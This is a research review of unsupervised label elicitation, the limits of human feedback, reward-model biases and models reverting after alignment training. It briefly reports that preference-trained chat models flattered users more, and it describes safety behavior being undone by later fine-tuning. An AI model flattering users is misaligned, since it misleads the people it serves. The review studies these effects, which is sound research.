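Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. To calculate each term, ICM puts the other labeled claims in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern the model picks up easily.

Labeling every claim "true" is also an easy pattern. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), a count of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labeled true. The full score is

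U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

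There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false, but only four remain if exactly one statement in each pair can be true. Under one of these, honesty and hacking unit tests (passing a program's automatic checks without doing the job) are both good. Under another, lying and correct code are both good. In these two cases, one label is a poor guide to the other. The remaining two are opposites, with honesty and correct code good under one, and lying and hacking good under the other.

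Logic alone doesn't favor either mirror image. The model can choose between them because it learned the meaning of "harmless" in pretraining, and so finds statements 2 and 4 more likely to be true than 1 and 3. The prior therefore groups honesty with correct code and also determines which group is the harmless one.

With 2,000 claims there are far too many possible labelings to check, so ICM searches by a method based on simulated annealing. It gives random labels to eight claims to begin with. At each step it picks a claim, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others. It resolves any contradictions this creates by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score. If U has gone up, ICM keeps the change. If U has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability

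exp(−d/T)

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at T = 10, but less than a 1% chance at T = 1. The search can therefore move away from bad initial labels early on. When Wen and colleagues made all of the initial labels wrong on one task, accuracy fell only moderately. ICM needed an average of two to four steps per claim.

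### Knowledge that a zero-shot test misses

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with base versions of Llama 3.1. The model judged solutions to grade school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They trained the model on about 2,000 to 2,500 labelled claims per task and measured its accuracy on new claims.

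| Task | Zero-shot | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | True or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The last column uses true labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and ICM scored within about a point of it on both. For Alpaca, the column uses human labels, each from a single annotator, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. So ICM's labels did better than one person's opinion, which is easier to beat than careful human labeling. The 2.5-point lead amounts to only about 23 of the 933 test comparisons.

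GPT-4o's labels are the kind RLAIF would use. GPT-4o was trained with OpenAI's human feedback, and its label for each claim came from a vote over ten attempts, but its labels were worse than ICM's on all three tasks.

The zero-shot scores are close to guessing, even though Wen and colleagues used a carefully optimized prompt from Askell and colleagues' earlier work. The model apparently had most of the knowledge it needed, but the prompt alone didn't bring it out. Comparing against such a low baseline can make feedback look far more valuable than it is. On GSM8K, training on true labels raised accuracy by 30 points over the zero-shot baseline. ICM raised it by 29 points without any true labels, so the information in the true labels added about one point.

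Wen and colleagues tested whether any mostly correct labels would work as well as ICM's on these tasks. They compared ICM's labels with labels that were equally accurate but had random errors. In this test, they put the labels in the prompt instead of training on them, and ICM's labels worked substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree more closely with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes in ICM's labels do less harm during learning, but the model will presumably keep making them.

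ICM should be most useful where people are bad at the task. Wen and colleagues tested this by having the model pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for true labels.

### How much of the method is necessary?

A follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested much simpler methods on the same tasks. The simplest was to put a few claims in the prompt with labels assigned at random. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with many correctly labeled examples in the prompt. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the examples probably helped by making the format and subject of the task clearer.

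On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example was enough for the model to perform within a point of how it did with correctly labeled examples. But on GSM8K, it reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones.

A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. With contradictions removed after each round, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained the model on labels made this way, which recovered 91% to 99% of the gain from training on true labels. So ICM's elaborate search may be unnecessary, although bootstrapping, like ICM, probably makes the labels more predictable from one another.

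They also found that the prompt in the original experiments ended with a stray space, which made Llama likely to continue with a number instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved the zero-shot score slightly and the score with random labels more. Formatting therefore explains only a small part of the low baseline.

A more serious problem is that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the true labels to decide which answers had to agree. If one answer in a group was obviously false to the model, the rule forced the correct label onto the rest of the group, which leaked real supervision into a method that is supposed to have none. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made performance on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, by contrast, the search almost always collapsed without its consistency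 rule, which was that two responses can't each be better than the other.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. They would have needed true labels to know when to stop at the peak. However, one of Wen's coauthors had independently replicated the findings with different code and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

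Whether human labels can be replaced depends more on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on true labels gained roughly another ten points. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They didn't test ICM at this size. A couple of thousand labels seem to do little more than bring out what the model already knows, and the model's own labels can do that about as well. Training on many more labels probably teaches the model something new, which requires the labels to be correct.

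### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a general chat assistant. The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by judging whether the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" was true of each pair. Production examples are too long for thousands to fit in one prompt, so this version trains the model on some of the labels and has it relabel the rest, over several rounds. Wen and colleagues then trained one reward model on the final labels and another on high-quality human labels from Anthropic's production process. They used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

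The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts.

These scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, not from people. Anthropic presumably trained that model on human labels, so the result means that the two assistants did about equally well by a model of human preferences. If anything, using this grader should have favored the assistant trained on similar human labels. But people might disagree with the grader, and all three reward models could make some of the same mistakes because they come from the same model family. Wen and colleagues also didn't train an assistant on shuffled labels, which would have shown how much of the progress depended on the labels.

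The assistant also depended on people, who chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", collected the prompts and response pairs, wrote the consistency rule and selected the tasks for reinforcement learning. In their announcement, *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM still needs something like a written task description or constitution, because ICM gives developers limited control over the model's behavior. They also say in the paper that people have to check whether the model interprets those instructions as intended.

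Testing the reward models directly gives a better idea of how many human labels ICM replaced. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, training with ICM on 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6% when both used Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. If more human labels always help, ICM replaced between 512 and 5,000 of them on this test.

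With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even 5,000 human labels. Human labels were more effective with the stronger Sonnet, although its better prior might be expected to make them less necessary. Human labels and a strong prior complemented each other on two hard parts of the test, one in chat and one in maths, where Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% while most reward models did little better than chance.

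### Tastes the model can't guess

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem per pair used the word "sun". That poem counted as better. They told the base model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The model could detect the word "sun" but had no reason to connect it with quality, so it presumably settled on another standard that fitted the poems just as well. The person could have supplied the missing information in one sentence, but searching through the model's own judgments could not have revealed it, because a person who hated the sun would have given the model exactly the same poems and instructions.

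This case is extreme, since few people judge poems by a single word. But everyday preferences, such as how formal a company wants its replies to be, can be arbitrary in the same way. The good result on Alpaca is consistent with this because its test labels were majority votes, which cancel out many individual quirks.

### When another concept is easier to find

With the sun poems, the model has no access to the right standard. A different problem arises when the model has learned the right standard but another one stands out more. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test for this. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM because it needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested several "probes", which are methods for finding a direction in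 the model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones.

The maths test paired one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. A sentence was then added to the prompt giving the answer a professor supposedly believed, chosen at random from the two, so always following the professor would give 50% accuracy. Most of the methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two. The professor's opinion apparently stood out to the model much more than the other changes did.

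Results were worse on LIAR, a fact-checking dataset of political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are unrelated in this dataset. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt asked about it, but all except one kind of method still tracked leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt asked about correctness. The exception combined many probes and was unreliable on the other datasets.

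A third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, methods would be confident about the maths and undecided about the opinions, but they were often about equally confident about both. Canavan and colleagues' summary of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such labels are consistent and easy to predict from one another, so a method that rewards both properties would not penalise them, and a developer could easily mistake the result for knowledge.

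Developers would want to use such methods where they have no reliable labels, so a failure may go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues noticed these failures only because they had the true labels for all their datasets. They also tried adding labeled examples from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, to guide the probes towards truth. This helped on some datasets but not reliably.

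### Where the supervision comes from

If ICM never sees a correct label, it is not obvious why it should find the truth at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on to the questions s₁, s₂, s₃ as

χ = log₂ p(a₁ | s₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | s₂, a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | s₃, a₁, a₂) + …

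This is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set. ICM's score is slightly different because the model predicts each label from all the others, not just from the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set you get by picking the most likely answer to each question. Qiu and colleagues use the example of someone's favorite sauces. Suppose a model gives mustard a 35% probability and mayonnaise 30% for burgers, and ketchup 35% and mayonnaise 30% for fries. Mustard and ketchup are each more likely than mayonnaise when judged separately. But if people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while mustard with ketchup has only 17.5%. Judging the answers separately ignores what the model has learned about how they go together.

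A set of answers with high coherence also has a short description. If a code is based on the model's predictions, writing the answers down takes about −χ bits, or 1.7 bits for mayonnaise on both and 2.5 for mustard with ketchup. Statisticians often penalize long descriptions, a form of regularization, because a complicated rule can fit a small sample by accident. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Given N randomly chosen questions with known answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

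|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For example, with 1,000 labeled questions and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that needs 100 bits could have an accuracy on the labeled questions that is off by up to 32 points. If it needs only 10 bits, the accuracy could be off by up to 11 points.

The right answers can have a short description only if they are already predictable to the model. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that produces the right answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice. On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining data, so the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised even though the search for coherent labels is unsupervised. This fits the result with the sun poems, since the model could not have learned that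 preference from its pretraining text.

However, the theorem doesn't directly cover ICM, because it applies to a method that combines coherence with accuracy on some labeled examples, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model can stand in for these examples, and they support this with a heuristic argument. They also note that the theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee, and that they haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularization in practice.

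An obvious objection is that conspiracy theories can be very coherent and still false. Qiu and colleagues reply that a false system of beliefs contradicts much of what the model read in pretraining, so it gets a lower score than the truth. This is plausible for well-documented facts, but the results on LIAR are a problem for it. Labels that follow political leaning are good answers to a question other than whether a statement is true, and nothing in the pretraining text contradicts them.

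Qiu and colleagues' own experiments show that pushing coherence too far can lower accuracy. They had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round typically came about halfway through, so many runs got worse afterwards. They recommend stopping early, but somebody has to check the answers to know when to stop. Their model had also already been through chat training, so the gain doesn't come purely from a pretrained prior.

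### Pretraining a reward model

If the supervision is in the prior, developers could also try to build a prior better suited to judging. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with POLAR, a method they describe in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They collected answers from many language models and trained a reward model to tell whether two answers to the same prompt came from the same model. This stage needed no human judgment, so they could generate as much training data as they wanted. In a second stage, they trained the reward model on human rankings of sets of three answers.

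POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer written by a person or a strong language model. A higher score means the two are more alike in the ways the human rankers favoured.

Dou and colleagues then removed parts of the method and used each resulting reward model to train the same chat model, InternLM3-8B-Instruct. It averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training. The columns show its average afterwards for two sizes of reward model.

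| Version of the reward model | 1.8 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR, with pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Reward-model pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one, a substantial part of their total gains of 6.1 and 6.7. The larger model may have needed it less because its ordinary language pretraining was already a better guide to good answers, though two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. Reward models without this pretraining were still competitive at predicting which answers people prefer, and fell behind mainly when they were used to train another model.

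The comparison always includes the human rankings, so it can't show how far reward-model pretraining would get without them. Pretraining alone would probably not get far, since recognizing that two answers come from different models doesn't show which is better. The reference answers supply some of that information for each prompt. Training the chat model to imitate them left its average at 56.4, so they were useful only with a reward model that could compare other answers with them.

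## What does human feedback supply that the prior cannot?

Human feedback is needed when the prior lacks information, such as one person's taste for poems about the sun. It also has to outweigh the prior when the prior leans towards something people don't want. On subjects that pretraining covered well, a model's own labels can match human ones.

### Revising answers with and without a user's comments

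Chat users often tell a model what was wrong with its last answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise flawed answers with and without such comments. They collected OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in these answers by swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing one name or number with another, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete a database's inactive users became a command to delete all of them. Gemini also wrote the simulated user comments, which explained how to fix the errors.

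Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 comments from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. Separately, it compared the revision made with feedback to the one made without it and chose the better one. The last column of the table covers the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem.

| Flawed answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
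|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models, especially the weaker one. But a careful reader could often find a planted error unaided, so the comment may only show the model where to look. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with vaguer comments on a smaller sample. Qwen fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when told what was wrong, and 80.8% when also given the solution. About a third of the benefit therefore came from a comment with no details. Qwen was apparently able to fix some of the errors but hadn't detected them.

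The results from real conversations are harder to interpret, because "fixed" there means only that the revision addressed the user's comment. A model that never saw the comment might have improved the answer in another way and got no credit. The judge's verdicts also agreed poorly with those of human checkers on real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The gains of 19 and 27 points are good evidence that models act on comments they have read, but weaker evidence that the answers got better.

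The experiment also left out many of the comments that would be hardest for a model to predict. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the comment is useful to that user but not to everyone who wants a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to filter out such comments, and only 47.9% of the comments remained.

### Can an AI judge see what the feedback fixed?

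The judge preferred Gemini's revision without feedback 37.8% of the time and its revision with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties, even though the revisions with feedback fixed more of the planted errors. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that answers regenerated from scratch beat answers that used the user's comments, but they used a reward model to compare them. Their result may reflect how the reward model scores answers more than how useful the comments were.

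Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge often failed to prefer it. In real conversations it preferred that revision only 34% of the time, but this is the least reliable figure. It counts ties as failures, so the judge didn't necessarily choose the worse answer in the other 66% of cases. The low kappa also means that many of the "fixed" verdicts may be wrong, and cases where two verdicts differ tend to contain more of these mistakes. The 54.6% for planted errors is better evidence of a real weakness in the judge.

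Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models are bad at judging what they can't fix themselves. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen, where only one revision in each pair had removed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment. Some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice, which could explain the gap, but anyone relying on the judge would still have the same problem.

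They speculate that users' comments contain information that isn't in the model's weights, but one of their own checks suggests a different explanation. When the judge compared each original answer with its corrupted copy, it chose the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. Even if every failure fell among the 205 planted errors that Gemini could fix only with feedback, the judge would have detected at least three quarters of them. Its weights apparently contained enough information to detect an error when nothing else differed, but it missed the error when the two answers also differed in style and detail. Developers who use an AI judge to decide whether human feedback is worth collecting could therefore underestimate the feedback's value.

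### Tastes that differ from person to person

The PRISM dataset contains ratings of language model answers, collected in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them to talk to four chat models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no PRISM data. The second was also given a description of the participant. Kirk and colleagues trained the third on everyone's PRISM ratings with DPO, and the fourth on the same ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each participant.

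| Model | Chosen after its first answer | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| With a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adjusted to each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Three quarters of the gain in ratings came from preferences pooled across participants. Adjusting the model to each person added about 1.5 points, and in the final rankings the difference between the two trained models wasn't statistically significant. Meta had already trained the generic model on human feedback, so these gains are in addition to any from that training.

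The small individual effect doesn't prove that people want nearly the same thing. Participants had given an average of only about 46 ratings each, which is not much data for learning a person's tastes. The experiment also didn't test a model adjusted to someone else's ratings, so it can't show how much of the 1.5 points came from the participant's own ratings.

Some of what the models learned from the ratings is of doubtful value. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model trained on pooled ratings lost much of its advantage, while the personalized one kept a significant advantage. Both trained models also flattered people more and acted more like a friend. Participants rewarded this in short conversations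 but might not want it in an assistant they use every day.

The study also tested how well GPT-4o could guess these preferences. It predicted the average preference well but would have been a poor substitute for asking a particular person. GPT-4o read each participant's profile, including their own description of how an AI should behave, and their conversations, then ranked the four models. Its overall ranking scores had a 0.99 correlation with the human ones, but it identified an individual's favorite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time, so the low figure isn't just due to people being inconsistent.

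*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports much larger differences between people. It ranked language models separately for each user and compared these rankings with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings. The two scoring methods are closely related, so the gap suggests that the individual rankings are noisy. Users probably do disagree about which model is best, but the 0.04 figure likely exaggerates how much.

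### Labeling rules that nobody wrote down

Groups of people can also share a convention that a model has no way of knowing. The Global Terrorism Database sorts more than 200,000 incidents by type of attack, such as bombing, kidnapping or "Unknown". In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) gave language models descriptions of 2,000 incidents and the list of categories, but no examples of how human coders had classified incidents. Meher scored the results with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every incident in a category and puts no other incidents in it.

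On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95, almost the same as the best model trained on the coders' decisions. On "Unknown", the label for attacks the coders found too unclear to classify, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.03, Gemini 0.07 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.09. ConfliBERT, a far smaller model trained on the coders' decisions, scored 0.65. A model can recognize a bombing from words like "explosion", but it can learn which attacks count as too unclear only from the coders, because no word identifies them.

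Meher tested only a basic prompt, so a sentence explaining "Unknown" might have helped. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested written explanations on a much wider range of tasks. They took 46 test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible label. The prompts included the papers' own label definitions, but Jev had not been trained on the tasks.

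Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on all eight where the original method hadn't been trained on the paper's labels, but on only four of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to conventions that the label names don't express. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. The attributions are partly a matter of judgment, since a language model proposed the causes and one of the researchers checked them.

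Writing the conventions down helped only modestly. Šuppa and Kopčan used prompts that an automated search had improved with labeled examples, and found 65 sentences in them that stated conventions. Adding just these sentences to the basic prompts raised scores by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full improved prompts. Training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 500 labeled examples closed a median of 97% of the gap between the basic prompts and the papers' own methods. The examples evidently conveyed much more than the written rules did, although the annotators might have explained their rules better than an automated search did.

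These labels give a model the same kind of information that correcting its wrong labels would, although they aren't feedback in the strict sense. Even a few hundred labels can be very valuable when they answer a question that the prior doesn't.

### Reward models with different values

A prior can also favor particular answers when the feedback doesn't. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so that the results wouldn't depend on the few answers a model happens to generate.

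They then compared the scores of words from two lists that psychologists use. One covers agency, or achieving one's own goals, and includes "success" and "capability". The other covers communion, or relationships with others, and includes "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively worded questions, reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and communion words lower. An earlier study examined two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The Llama-based model's top answers were variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model's were variations of "Love".

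Gemma's and Llama's reward models both had more communion words (about relationships) than agency words (about achievement) among their ten highest-scoring answers, but the gap was larger for Gemma's. Gemma's models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models. The formula behind DPO treats the change from one model to another as if a reward had caused it, so they asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They scored each word by

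½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps very unlikely words from dominating. A word with q = 0.6 and p = 0.1 scores about 0.63, while one with q = 0.001 and p = 0.0001 scores only about 0.001, although its probability differs by a larger ratio. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" came first. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

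These were chat models, which had already been trained on human feedback. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern of word probabilities in the pretrained versions of one Llama and one Gemma model, so the difference probably began in pretraining.

### How much feedback removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using the same preferences and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

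That number doesn't apply to every model. When Christian and colleagues added reward models based on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, the gap remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two publicly available reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its leanings. Christian and colleagues' own training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and updating the whole model might have removed the difference sooner.

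Nobody can say whether "Love" or "Freedom" is the right answer, so neither result is a mistake. The annotators' preferences can't explain why the two reward models differed, because both models were trained on the same preferences. Probably few of the comparisons had anything to do with love or freedom, and where the feedback doesn't address a question, the prior determines the answer. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the study doesn't measure how much these differences would change an assistant's ordinary conversations.

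In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed in full answers during training after pretraining. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on demonstrations changed these opinions quickly. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 points when it learned from conversations with GPT-3.5, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. The same base model became more supportive of immigration when it learned from a different set of demonstrations. So the opinions a model expresses can depend considerably on which demonstrations a developer chooses, and not only on pretraining.

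Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though their results vary. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points, while DPO raised it by one. They attribute the generally weak effect to the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets expressing nearly the same values, so that training on them does little to move the model in either direction. When they built comparisons between answers with clearly different values, preference training did change the model's opinions. A developer who wants to correct a leaning therefore needs comparisons between answers that differ on it, and adding 100,000 comparisons on unrelated subjects might do little.

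### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

Even when feedback has changed a model's behavior, later training can undo the change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They compare the pretraining data and the smaller dataset used to align the model with two connected springs. When further training disturbs the model,

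(size of the dataset) × (change in how well the model fits it)

is roughly the same for both. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data should therefore worsen about 10,000 times as much.

To test this, Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples did better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

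The theory fits these experiments only loosely. Its main theorem describes a model that learns from all the data together, while developers train in stages. The second set of examples also pushed the models directly towards bad behavior, so a falling score doesn't by itself show a return to pretraining. A pull towards a shared starting point would explain why the scores came closer together, but not why the models that started out best ended up worst. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that some training examples trigger much more reversion than others. The strongest triggers are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written, so reversion doesn't depend only on the amount of data.

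Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that doesn't give pretraining a special role. In its simplest form, the "rebound force" during further training on demonstrations is

−a · N₊ + (1 − a) · N₋

where a is the probability that the model gives a good answer. N₊ measures how narrow the model's good answers are, and N₋ does the same for its bad ones. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it is 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it picks equally among ten.

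If both kinds of answer have a narrowness of 0.5, a model that gives good answers 90% of the time has a rebound force of −0.40, which pushes it towards bad answers. At 10%, the force is +0.40 and pushes it towards good ones. Training on many similar examples makes answers narrower and so strengthens the rebound, which might explain why the models with the most positive training fell furthest. Experiments by Huang and colleagues on safety training with more and less varied data were consistent with this prediction.

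They also found that the earlier training isn't entirely lost. After later training had weakened a model's safe behavior, a second round of safety training restored it substantially faster than the first round had produced it. The same thing happened when they trained models to write with a positive or negative tone. A pull towards pretraining wouldn't explain this by itself, because a model that had simply returned to its prior would need as much feedback the second time as the first.
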